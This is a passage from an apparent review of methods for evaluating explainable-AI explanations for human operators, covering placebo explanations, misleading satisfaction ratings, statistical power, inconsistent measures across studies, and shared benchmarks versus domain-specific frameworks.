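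An earlier chess experiment had similar results. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave people puzzles in which one sequence of moves was best. Some people received placebo explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and others received informative ones that named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking a king and a rook at once. People with placebos scored highest during practice, but their average score fell by 21% once the help stopped. People with informative explanations kept up their scores and did significantly better in the test than the placebo group. The groups' satisfaction did not differ measurably.

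The chess result is weaker evidence than the pension result because the researchers excluded 44% of the test attempts, including failures that a test of learning should count. They excluded attempts that people did not finish, that took more than five minutes or that contained more than ten mistakes.

The researchers predicted that placebos would satisfy people more than no explanation would, but neither study found a measurable increase in satisfaction. The results therefore show only that people weren't more satisfied with the better text, not that any text will please them. Both studies recruited members of the public online, so neither shows how professionals would rate an empty explanation. Some of the chess players called themselves experts, but the researchers found no sign that self-rated skill was associated with better performance. Amarasinghe and colleagues did give placebos to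 professional fraud analysts, but they compared the analysts' decisions rather than their satisfaction.

### Preferences that change with the task

Satisfaction can also depend on what people are doing when researchers ask about it. The best-known demonstration is *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). In the study, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

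In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, and 62% preferred the similar plates. In the second, people used the AI's answer to make their own decision. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the list of ingredients. A team that relied on the prediction task would have chosen the explanation that most people liked less when making their own decisions.

It would also have missed a difference in performance, because predictions were equally accurate with both explanations. When people made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the similar plates but only 48% with the ingredients, the explanation they preferred.

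When the AI was right, however, participants did slightly better with the ingredients than with the similar plates (81% against 78%), though that difference could be chance. Taken at face value, the results imply that the similar plates would lead to more correct decisions only if the AI were right less than about 83% of the time. For a more accurate AI, the ingredients, which participants preferred, would be better unless the AI's mistakes were especially serious.

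Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can simply accept the AI's answer. They also ran think-aloud sessions in which 11 people made their own decisions, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention. Think-aloud sessions with analysts could show a preference that disappears during a busy shift.

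Baer and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may help people predict the AI without helping them make decisions. But they argue that an explanation that can't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to help them in practice. This is plausible when an explanation is supposed to help people understand the model, but less plausible when it helps by prompting an analyst to check the travel calendar, because the analyst can benefit without being able to predict the model.

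### Experts who misread their tools

Technical knowledge does not guarantee that people judge explanations well. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reported how data scientists used SHAP and another tool for examining models. The researchers gave 11 data scientists a model with six common problems to find, most of them planted in the data. For example, they had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. The participants found an average of 2.5 problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

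Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. The researchers showed about half of the participants charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs seemed the most important. These participants were less confident in the model, but not measurably less confident in the explanations.

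In the survey, however, people who were more confident that they understood the charts were also better at reading values from them, with a correlation of 0.49. Reading a value correctly is a simpler skill than knowing what it implies about the model.

A later experiment, in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), tested that harder skill by asking 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a dataset and a model. Some had only the ordinary code, while others also had SHAP charts, charts from a simpler model or one of two interactive dashboards. People with only the ordinary code were right 59% of the time, compared with 41% to 44% for the other groups, and took about 20 minutes on average instead of three to five. The charts seem to have led people to stop at the first plausible answer.

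The design may exaggerate the harm. Each question included a wrong answer that the charts made look obvious, which would mainly mislead people who relied on them. The group without charts could also open hints, at least one of which contained the missing chart, and they used about twice as many hints as people with static charts. The 17-point difference is also less than one question out of five.

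In this experiment, more confident people were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. This may be partly because the group without charts was both more cautious and more accurate, so the correlation does not show that confident people did worse than others using the same tool. A manager who chose the tool with the most confident users could still easily choose badly.

### What the cheap measures are still good for

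People who use ratings can reply that an explanation can only help if someone reads it. Buçinca and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI system and follow its advice. If so, a low rating would be an easy way to spot a panel that analysts will ignore.

The evidence that ratings predict adoption is thin. In the 2020 survey, data scientists who found the explanations more reasonable were also more willing to deploy the model. But they were only stating an intention, and they were about as willing when the researchers had scrambled the charts. To show that ratings predict adoption, researchers would have to collect ratings in the first week and count how often analysts opened the explanations some months later. Even then, more use would be a benefit only if the explanations improved decisions or at least saved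 time.

There is a better case for fidelity scores, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend as debugging tools. Nearly a hundred data scientists saw scrambled charts with the wrong names and did not become measurably less confident in them. A deletion test would probably have exposed the error, because removing the input at the top of the chart would hardly have changed the model's output. A security centre could run the same test after every software update to catch an explanation that has started to describe the wrong column of a log.

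A team could use a fidelity score to reject bad explanations even if the score cannot predict which of two sound explanations will help analysts more. Baer and colleagues' results suggest a similar distinction, since they found clear harm from large errors but could not tell whether small ones mattered. Nobody has established what the cut-off score should be, and it may differ between a tier-1 analyst who glances at the explanation and a tier-3 analyst who uses it to adjust the detection rule.

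### Taking all three measures from the same operators

None of these experiments combined fidelity scores with working operators' ratings and enough of their decisions to measure the effect. A study could do this using old alerts with known outcomes. Analysts would see the AI's recommendation either alone or with one of several explanations, decide whether to escalate, and then rate any explanation they saw for clarity, relevance and actionability. They would give these ratings before learning whether their decisions were right, to avoid the problem in the pension study. A program would calculate the fidelity of every explanation.

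The explanations should vary widely in quality, because no measure can predict differences that don't exist. They should include a placebo and a fluent text that misstates the model's reasons. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What analysts see with the recommendation | Fidelity, 0 to 1 | Rated clear | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 74% |
| Placebo | 0.1 | 80% | 74% |
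| SHAP chart | 0.9 | 50% | 75% |
| Fluent text with wrong reasons | 0.3 | 85% | 72% |
| Fluent text that matches SHAP | 0.9 | 85% | 81% |

Neither fidelity nor clarity alone predicts which explanations help here. The SHAP chart has high fidelity but hardly helps, and the text with wrong reasons is clear but does harm. Together the two measures identify the best explanation, the only one that is both faithful and clear. This pattern is worth testing for because Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked performance only when the heatmaps were correct. If this pattern held across several kinds of alert, a centre could choose explanations with a fidelity check and a short questionnaire, and reserve full trials for important changes.

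Researchers would also have to allow for chance in the decisions. Suppose ten analysts judge each alert with an explanation, ten others judge it without one, and about 75% of decisions are right. Chance alone would typically shift the measured benefit for one alert by about 19 percentage points. If the true benefit typically varied by 10 points between alerts, even a score that predicted the true benefit perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.46 with the measured benefit. A correlation of 0.3 might be a good result, so researchers should calculate this maximum before they dismiss a rating or score.

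A smaller test is already possible because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have published the records of all 3,735 reviews, including participants' decisions, confidence and clarity ratings. Anyone could check whether participants did better on cases where they rated the explanation clear, and whether they accepted more of the model's mistakes when an explanation had made them more confident.

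## Why results from different studies are hard to compare

A security centre that cannot afford its own trial could try to rely on trials run by others. Its managers would need several studies that tested similar explanations, measured the same thing and described their participants. Reviews of the research suggest that such studies would be hard to find.

### How many studies test explanations on people

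For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian for three months to design a search of a large database. The search returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

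The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before a few words such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested explanations on users. Nora Smith, a member of Suh's team, says in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* that deciding whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast".

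The centre cares more about the quality of these studies than their number. Pičulin and colleagues conclude that most of the user studies they analysed are hard to reproduce, lack a baseline or placebo explanations, and don't reflect real users and working conditions. In some of the tests that Suh and colleagues counted, participants did little more than answer yes or no to whether they thought an output was explainable.

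Reviews of evaluation methods found little common practice. In *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) examined 73 papers that compared at least two conditions, such as an explanation and no explanation. Only 19 used a questionnaire or other evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, which covers 97 papers, found that about half of those that tested whether explanations increase trust reported an increase. A newer review, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), still lists the lack of scientific consensus and of standard procedures among the field's open problems.

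### What a meta-analysis has to leave out

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, shows how few results anyone can combine. Haag found 235 reports of experiments that tested a relevant type of explanation and measured people's performance, but could use only 27 of them:

| Reason for leaving a report out | Reports |
|---|---|
| No control group that worked without AI or with the AI's output alone | 82 |
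| The same people worked under several of the conditions | 47 |
| No objective measure of right and wrong decisions | 37 |
| People did not have the explanation during the task | 19 |
| People predicted the model's output instead of making a decision | 15 |
| No standard deviation, and no reply when Haag asked for it | 8 |
| Used in the analysis | 27 |

Not all of these differences are faults. For example, a forward simulation test is a reasonable way to study understanding, but its results cannot be averaged with results from studies of decisions about real cases.

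Haag left out the 47 studies in which each person tried every condition, because what people learn in one condition can carry over to the next. This is a problem for anyone interested in operators, since researchers particularly favour this design when they need scarce professionals, according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*. Haag's rule would exclude the experiments with three fraud analysts because they used this design.

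In the experiments that remained, explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations over the AI's output alone (95% range 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of less than one point. The average improvement was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

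When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the average hardly changed, but most of the inconsistency among the remaining results disappeared. This suggests that experiments with similar designs and the same measure conflict less than the literature as a whole seems to, although removing outliers makes any set of results look more consistent.

### Different words for one property, and one word for several

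Baer and colleagues point out that researchers use "correctness", "faithfulness" and "fidelity" for the same property. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) looked at eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found other properties that have several names, as well as names that have several definitions.

Results are especially easy to misread when studies use the same word for different qualities, because readers may not notice the difference. In the optical-network study, a text counted as "correct" if it matched the SHAP values. In the Microsoft study of cloud incidents, a suggestion counted as "correct" if it was helpful and relevant given the actual cause. A text could meet one standard and fail the other, so the first study's 97.5% correct and the second's 3.5 out of 5 do not measure the same quality.

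Studies also measure trust in different ways. Some researchers ask people whether they trust the system, while others count how often people follow its advice. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes a medical study that did both. Explanations led people to follow the advice more often but did not measurably increase the trust they reported, so the same experiment could count for or against the claim that explanations increase trust. Kim and colleagues used 30 partly overlapping categories for the 73 papers they reviewed, including six for different ways of measuring trust in a system.

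*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that researchers also differ over what counts as an action, what information an explanation can contain, and what belongs to the interface rather than the AI system. Suppose an analyst is reviewing an alert about a clerk. One research team counts only closing or escalating the alert as an action, while another also counts calling the clerk. An explanation that prompts the analyst to call the clerk is actionable in the second team's study but not in the first's.

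### Home-made and altered scales

Many researchers write their own questions, as *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) also found. Nine of the studies covered in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* measured trust with their own questions, and five of them used a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation".

Researchers who borrow a scale often change it. Kim and colleagues found five studies that used a well-known trust questionnaire by McKnight and colleagues (2002), originally written about online shops. One study kept all eleven statements about the shop's competence, goodwill and honesty. Another used one of the four statements about competence and one of the three about goodwill. A third used three about competence and two about goodwill, with some of the wording taken from a later questionnaire. The scores from these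 studies are not interchangeable, even though all five cite the same source.

Kim and colleagues say that none of four studies used Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale in its original form, which they describe as nine statements with three possible answers. This description seems to fit the draft that experts judged, not the scale published in 2018. Two of the studies used eight statements with five-point answers, which matches the published scale. Another used five statements with seven-point answers, and the fourth did not report which statements it used.

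Researchers can rescale seven-point ratings to five points, but they can't recover ratings for statements that a study left out. If one team drops a statement that people tend to rate low, its average score will be higher even if its explanation is no better.

### Different control conditions

In Haag's analysis, people who had AI with explanations did better than people who had no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had AI without explanations by only 0.09. Two teams could therefore test the same alert screen and report very different benefits only because the first team's control group saw no AI output and the second team's did.

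Even the "AI alone" condition differs between studies. In some experiments, the control group saw only the AI's prediction, while in others it also saw the AI's confidence. An analyst reviewing an alert would see only "suspicious" in the first case, but would also see "0.91" in the second. An explanation has less to add in the second case because the analyst already knows that the model's confidence was high.

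Many studies, like Rajhans's, compare types of explanation only with each other, so their results can't be compared with those of studies that tested different types. If counterfactuals beat SHAP in one study and past cases beat LIME in another, a manager still doesn't know whether counterfactuals beat past cases, or whether any of the four is worth showing.

### Students and crowd workers in place of operators

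Kim and colleagues sorted the 77 user studies in their 73 papers by who took part:

| Participants | Studies | Average number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who would use the system, such as doctors or teachers | 26 | 24 |
| Members of the public who would use it, such as social media users | 18 | 141 |
| People who would not use it, usually recruited online | 33 | 165 |

Professionals took part in a third of the studies but made up only about 7% of participants. An average that weights each person equally would therefore almost entirely reflect non-professionals.

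Suh and colleagues report that many papers used students, who are easier to find than professionals, to test tools meant for cybersecurity experts, pilots or doctors. Of the 128 papers they reviewed, 13 did not report the number of participants, and many did not report the participants' expertise or whether participants knew the researchers.

Tests with stand-ins sometimes give similar results to tests with real operators. In the circuit-board experiments, heatmaps helped people recruited online nearly as much as they helped factory workers. But in one study described in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, explanations improved novices' performance and worsened experts'. The results may differ because anyone can learn to spot a missing component in a photograph with a little practice, whereas a student triaging login alerts lacks most of what an analyst knows about normal activity. A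 team that tests only students cannot tell whether its results would hold for experienced operators.

### Different tasks, interfaces and AI accuracy

Small changes to a task can change the result. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes a study of self-driving cars in which explanations increased trust when people watched a simulation but not when they watched real footage. In another study, people tried to edit a text to change the model's output. This task revealed differences between explanations that did not show up when people only predicted the output.

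Studies that test different explanations usually use different interfaces too. One team shows SHAP as a bar chart of four inputs and another as a paragraph, so a difference between their results could come from the format. Haag found no reliable difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, as one would expect if the details of the screen and the task matter more than the type of explanation.

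The AI's accuracy can reverse a study's result. Given the 73% threshold in the earlier worked example, two teams with identical analysts and explanations could reach opposite conclusions if one team's model was right 65% of the time and the other's 85%. Sokol and Vogt (2024) say in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that researchers rarely acknowledge how much the model's quality can skew an evaluation. Haag could not test the effect of model accuracy because either too few studies reported the necessary figures or the studies were too alike.

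### Private operational data

The best way to find out why two results differ is to run both explanations on the same cases. In studies of operators, this is often impossible because the data can't be shared. Security logs, for example, contain employees' names and habits and reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use, so few centres would publish them. Amarasinghe and colleagues could check the first fraud experiment because they worked with the same retailer and the same analysts. A team without that access could have repeated the method on another company's payments, but if the results had differed, the team couldn't have ruled out that those payments were easier to judge.

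Researchers without a partner company often use public data. Some of the resulting tasks, such as predicting house prices or people's incomes, have no real operators, and Kim and colleagues call these "playground" applications. Public data make experiments easy to repeat, but the experiments may have little to do with anyone's job.

### Small samples

Even two identical studies can appear to contradict each other if they are small. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The approximate numbers of people they need are

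everyone sees both conditions: n = (2.8 / d)²
two separate groups: n = 2 × (2.8 / d)² in each group

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. In the first formula, d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of people's gains. In the second, it is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. Exact calculations, which require slightly more people, give these numbers:

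| Effect (d) | Everyone sees both conditions | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 26 in each |
| 0.5 | 34 | 64 in each |
| 0.2 | 199 | 394 in each |
| 0.09, Haag's average | about 970 | about 1,940 in each |

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* mentions a study in which 14 medical professionals worked under every condition. A study of that size and design has 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If analysts' gains have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation would have to raise accuracy by about 8 points. The average study of professionals in Kim and colleagues' review had 24 people. If they were split into two groups of 12, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

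Suppose the explanation really raises accuracy by 2 points, and ten studies test it on the same kind of analyst, with 14 analysts in each. Only about one of the ten would find a statistically significant effect. A measured gain would have to be at least 5.8 points to be significant, so that study would overstate the benefit by a factor of at least 2.9. The other nine would report no significant difference, which readers might take to mean that explanations don't work. Even with 80% power, there is a 32% chance that only one of two identical studies detects a real effect.

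Standardised effects can also mislead readers who compare studies in which everyone sees both conditions with studies that use separate groups. Suppose analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and their individual gains have a standard deviation of 10. An 8-point improvement is then an effect of 0.8 (8/10) in the first design but 0.53 (8/15) in the second. A meta-analysis can correct for this if the papers report enough detail, but eight of the reports Haag had to leave out did not give enough information to calculate a standard deviation.

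*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) examined 220 user studies and found that most gave no reason for their sample size and most drew conclusions about people beyond the group they studied. This may be partly because most explainable AI researchers have not learned to design experiments with people, according to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies of heatmaps. The review adds that researchers with that training often simulate the AI because they can't build one, so the better experiments may also be less realistic.

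### Two operator studies side by side

The second fraud experiment and the circuit-board experiment are among the best studies of professionals. Both compared an AI score alone with the same score plus an explanation. In the table, each arrow points from the result without the explanation to the result with it. The fraud figures are for SHAP explanations.

| | Fraud analysts | Factory workers |
|---|---|---|
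| People | 3, in every condition | 48, each in one condition |
| Explanation | List of six inputs | Heatmap |
| Bad cases | 15% of payments | 14% of circuit boards |
| Main measure | Revenue lost: 8.9% → 9.7% | Balanced accuracy: 88.6% → 96.3% |
| Bad cases caught | 49.3% → 38.4% | 82.0% → 93.0% |
| Good cases approved | 88.0% → 89.6% | 95.2% → 99.6% |
| Time per case | 51 s → 67 s | About 10 s, no slower |

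The main measures in the fraud and factory studies cannot be compared directly. The factory study has no figure for lost revenue because nobody put a price on a missed defect. Balanced accuracy can still be compared, because the fraud study's published accuracy and fraud rate are enough to calculate the share of good payments approved, and from that the balanced accuracy. The fraud analysts' balanced accuracy was 68.7% without SHAP and 64.0% with it, a fall of 4.7 points, while the factory workers' rose by 7.7 points.

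If the decisions are independent, the 95% range for the change in the fraud analysts' accuracy is from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 4. Under the same assumption, the gap between the two studies is about 12 points, with a range of roughly 3 to 22. The real uncertainty is greater because only three analysts took part. The heatmap probably did more for accuracy in its setting than SHAP did for the analysts, but the studies differed in too many other ways for the table to show why.

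Most pairs of operator studies have no measure in common. The power-plant operators at Boxberg rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, while the trial of CORTEX measured minutes per alert, workload and whether trust matched the model's confidence, and there is no way to convert one set of results into the other. A reader can compare only what the participants said. For example, both groups wanted to see similar past cases.

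### Is the variety justified?

Sokol and Vogt defend some of this variety. They argue that an accurate explanation can still be useless for a particular job, so the criteria should depend on who will use it and for what. They think XAI is unlikely to have a single evaluation formula and that inconsistent findings are unsurprising when the settings differ. A retailer has good reason to count lost revenue, and a factory to count missed defects. If both had to use a general satisfaction score, their studies would be easier to compare but less useful to either company.

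Differences between workplaces are a good reason for studies to use different tasks, different screens and some different measures. They also justify differences in the AI's accuracy, provided that each team uses a realistic figure and reports it. But they don't justify using "correct" for two different properties, dropping half the statements from a scale, or leaving out the control group. They don't justify small samples either, although a shortage of operators may excuse those. Nor do they explain why data are kept private, since a company would have a duty to protect its logs even if every centre did identical work. And if results depend on who uses the explanation, a test on students is a poor guide to how well it would help analysts.

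Differences between jobs are also easier to discover when the methods are the same. Kim and colleagues describe interviews with staff at two financial businesses, one that approved credit and one that looked for fraudulent claims. Both groups were specialists without technical training, and both saw a score with a list of the most important inputs. The fraud staff found the list inadequate because they needed to combine the facts into a plausible story of how someone had committed the fraud. The credit staff did not mention this need, probably because they already checked one factor at a time in their work. Since the users, the output and the explanation were so similar, the job is the most likely reason for the difference. If one group had rated a chart and the other had timed its decisions with a written summary, nobody could have drawn that conclusion.

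## One shared benchmark or a framework for each domain

Both sides of the dispute over a common benchmark can cite the fraud and credit staff in Kim and colleagues' review. Supporters can point out that matching methods revealed how the two groups' needs differed. Those who prefer separate frameworks can reply that a benchmark built around credit decisions would have missed what the fraud staff needed.

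### Common instruments

A team that wants to test an explanation on people has to choose cases, train a model, build a website and pick measures. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *OpenHEXAI*, offer ready-made versions of all of these. OpenHEXAI is free software that adds human participants to OpenXAI, the benchmark of computed scores. It standardises:

- the cases, from seven datasets on finance, criminal justice and education, with two trained models for each
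- the explanations, from six feature attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME
- the procedure, which consists of instructions, a check that participants have read them, 20 decisions and a questionnaire
- the measures, which include accuracy, time, over-reliance, under-reliance and whether decisions are equally accurate for different groups of people
- the reporting, through an "evaluation card" of questions, such as whether the participants are experts and whom the researchers excluded

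It also estimates how many participants a study needs and what they will cost.

Even a common instrument has to define its measures precisely. Ma and colleagues describe over-reliance as the proportion of instances in which a person adopts a wrong prediction. In the earlier worked example, analysts with explanations accepted 16 of the 20 wrong outputs among 100 alerts. Their over-reliance could be 80% (of the wrong outputs) or 16% (of all the alerts), and readers need to know which one the software calculates.

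The procedure suits large groups of people recruited online better than small groups of professionals. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each participant sees only about four wrong outputs. Twelve analysts would see about 48 between them, too few to estimate over-reliance precisely.

The greater problem for operators is that none of the datasets comes from operations. A security centre could load its own alerts, but the software handles only tabular data, not timelines or written reports. Since its release, most studies of operators have used their own cases and measures, as ContextBuddy, CORTEX and the optical-network study did.

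An experimental design may be easier to reuse than a dataset, because each domain can supply its own cases. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where 20 researchers spent four days in spring 2025 working on reusable designs. One of them, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications. The group defined a much shorter list:

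| Criterion | Meaning | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | How well users believe they understand the model and explanation | Questionnaire |
| Actual understanding | How accurate that understanding is | Predicting the model's output |
| Fidelity | How accurately the explanation reflects the model's decision-making | Removing an input the explanation names |
| Stability | Whether similar cases get similar explanations | Comparing explanations for similar cases |
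| Team performance | How good the decisions of the person and AI together are | The task's usual score |
| Self-reported trust | How much users say they trust the system | Questionnaire |
| Appropriate reliance | How appropriately users follow the AI's advice | Recording when users switch to the AI's answer |

The group did not want every study to treat these criteria as equally important. For example, it considered fidelity and stability essential for someone auditing a model, but team performance and reliance irrelevant. The participants included Kacper Sokol, who with Vogt had defended the variety in evaluation.

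In the design closest to an operator's work, nurses have one free intensive-care bed and ten patients. Each nurse chooses a patient, sees the AI's ranking and then makes a final choice. One group sees only the ranking, another also sees a counterfactual, and a third also sees a feature attribution comparing two patients. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong rankings. With few changes, this design would work for an analyst who has time to investigate only one of ten alerts.

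However, the design for nurses has no placebo group and leaves open how many nurses and decisions a study needs. In a companion design, for doctors who correct a tumour classifier, Stumpf and colleagues recommend including three errors in 20 images. They say it is unclear whether researchers should tell participants the AI's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. Three errors in 20 means 85% accuracy, so telling doctors 95% would mislead them about how carefully to check. The report includes no results from any of the designs, so it doesn't show how well they work.

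The lightest form of standardisation is a list of questions for every paper. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, propose five:

- Does the paper define precisely what it wants the explanation to achieve?
- Could an experiment prove its main claim wrong?
- Does it test fidelity in a way that suits that goal?
- Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
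- Does it test the explanation with people in the intended setting, or at least use a substitute that others have validated for that task?

A team working on the clerk's alert would have to claim something a trial could disprove, such as that tier-1 analysts miss fewer attacks with the SHAP table than with the score alone. A claim that the table "helps trust" would not pass.

To show that such a list is needed, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers from leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining a goal for explanations and 11% as including a user study. They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only four had run a user study.

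The checklist appeared in 2026, so few published studies can have used it yet. Its authors write that they "do not advocate a single universal benchmark" because tasks, users and goals vary by domain. They want researchers to answer the same questions using different tests for each domain.

### Frameworks for one domain

The best argument for a domain framework is that it can identify problems a general scale would miss. Okada and colleagues combined their interviews with security practitioners with 13 public guidelines on handling incidents. Their eleven criteria for a security report are, in shortened form:

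| Purpose | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Helping readers decide | 1. A clear and persuasive conclusion<br>2. Concrete next actions, in order of priority<br>3. A clear account of the effect on the customer or business<br>4. Content, tone and detail that suit the reader's role |
| Explaining the event | 5. Accurate facts, with assumptions and limits<br>6. Local context, such as what a machine is for<br>7. The technical meaning of events, beyond a list of logs<br>8. Several ways of establishing that behaviour is abnormal, such as trends and comparisons |
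| Accounting for the analysis | 9. A structure that makes the main points easy to follow<br>10. Clear links between evidence and conclusions<br>11. Clear limits on what the analysts investigated and who is responsible for the rest |

The language model's paragraph about the clerk does well on the first two criteria because it states a conclusion and recommends locking the account. It fails the sixth and eighth because it leaves out whether the clerk is travelling and how much the clerk normally copies. A designer would know from these two failures what to add, but not from a low satisfaction score.

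But the criteria are for reports about alerts, not explanations of a model's output. None covers fidelity, so a report could meet all eleven and still misstate why the model raised the alert.

Practitioners in the same domain also disagree. A practitioner who reviewed the draft checklist objected that prescribing concrete responses is not a security centre's job, and Okada and colleagues made the items on responses optional. But the tier-1 analysts in Rastogi and colleagues' study wanted recommended actions above all. When two experienced people applied the draft checklist to ten real reports, they agreed only a little over 60% of the time on whether a report satisfied an item. Two people who said yes or no at random, with equal probability, would agree 50% of the time.

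Okada and colleagues then tested whether language models could apply the criteria. Their system, MESSALA, has a model score a report quickly, score it again using detailed instructions, and combine the two results. The rank correlation between its scores and practitioners' average ratings of 50 reports ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, depending on the model.

GPT-4.1 mini gave the best result, but a simple prompt with the same checklist reached 0.65, so MESSALA's extra steps hardly improved the model's ranking. They mainly lowered its scores, which reduced the typical error from 1.24 to 0.89 points on a five-point scale. These are old models, and current ones may do better with either prompt.

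The researchers also planted defects in 44 good reports, for example by removing the reasons for a conclusion. MESSALA clearly identified 29 of the defects and partly identified another nine, compared with 16 and 15 for the simple prompt. It costs about four cents a report, so it could be a useful first check before a senior analyst reads the report. It is less clear how well MESSALA would judge reports of real attacks, because all 40 real reports in the rating test concluded that the alert was harmless.

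Aviation has different priorities, including the timing of an explanation. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set objectives for companies that seek approval for AI systems. Explanations for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users should be clear, help them judge whether an output is appropriate, and suit the task and the user's expertise. Companies should also decide when to show an explanation, based on how urgent the situation is, and let users request more detail. A controller with two aircraft converging does not have the minute that a fraud analyst may have to read an explanation. Each company is responsible for showing that its explanations meet the objectives.

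AI4REALNET, a European research project, uses a separate simulator for each of its three domains: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Simulators suit this work because researchers can give every operator the same emergency and know what would have happened after a different decision. That avoids a serious problem with old security alerts, whose outcomes are often unknown.

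Researchers in IT operations have built benchmarks for diagnosis but have paid much less attention to explanation. OpenRCA gives language models the records of 335 software failures and scores whether they identify the cause. ITBench sets similar tasks in simulated IT environments and includes repairs. As published in 2025, both check the AI system's answer against a known fault but don't measure whether an engineer understood the diagnosis. CloudIR-Bench and Incident-Arena don't measure this either. In mobile networks, researchers have not even agreed on how to score predictions. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* lists both explainability and inconsistent measures among the open problems.

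Medicine shows what may happen when a domain has many more studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 user studies and produced a framework of defined properties, with guidelines on which to measure. The review excluded 18 papers because their participants lacked the relevant knowledge. A similar rule in security would have excluded ContextBuddy's test on people from outside the field.

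These studies share a domain but differ in what they examined and what they found. The review lists 29 as dealing with trust, 23 with performance, and only one with correctness, its term for fidelity. Four examined whether experience affected performance, and each reached a different result.

In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues found similar problems in 42 papers whose participants were medical practitioners. Many papers did not describe the screen the participants saw, few tested whether their results were statistically significant, and many assessed an explanation without comparing it with anything. None of these faults is specific to medicine, so a general checklist could have caught all three. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also took their starting definitions from an earlier, general framework, so their work supports common definitions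 as well as guidelines for each domain.

### What the law and standards require

A law could settle part of the dispute by prescribing a test, but the EU's AI Act does not. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under Article 14, the people overseeing these systems must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and disregard or override the output. These requirements are close to what is measured under the second view, but neither article names a test or a minimum score, so a developer could try to satisfy them with a trial, a questionnaire or just a well-written manual.

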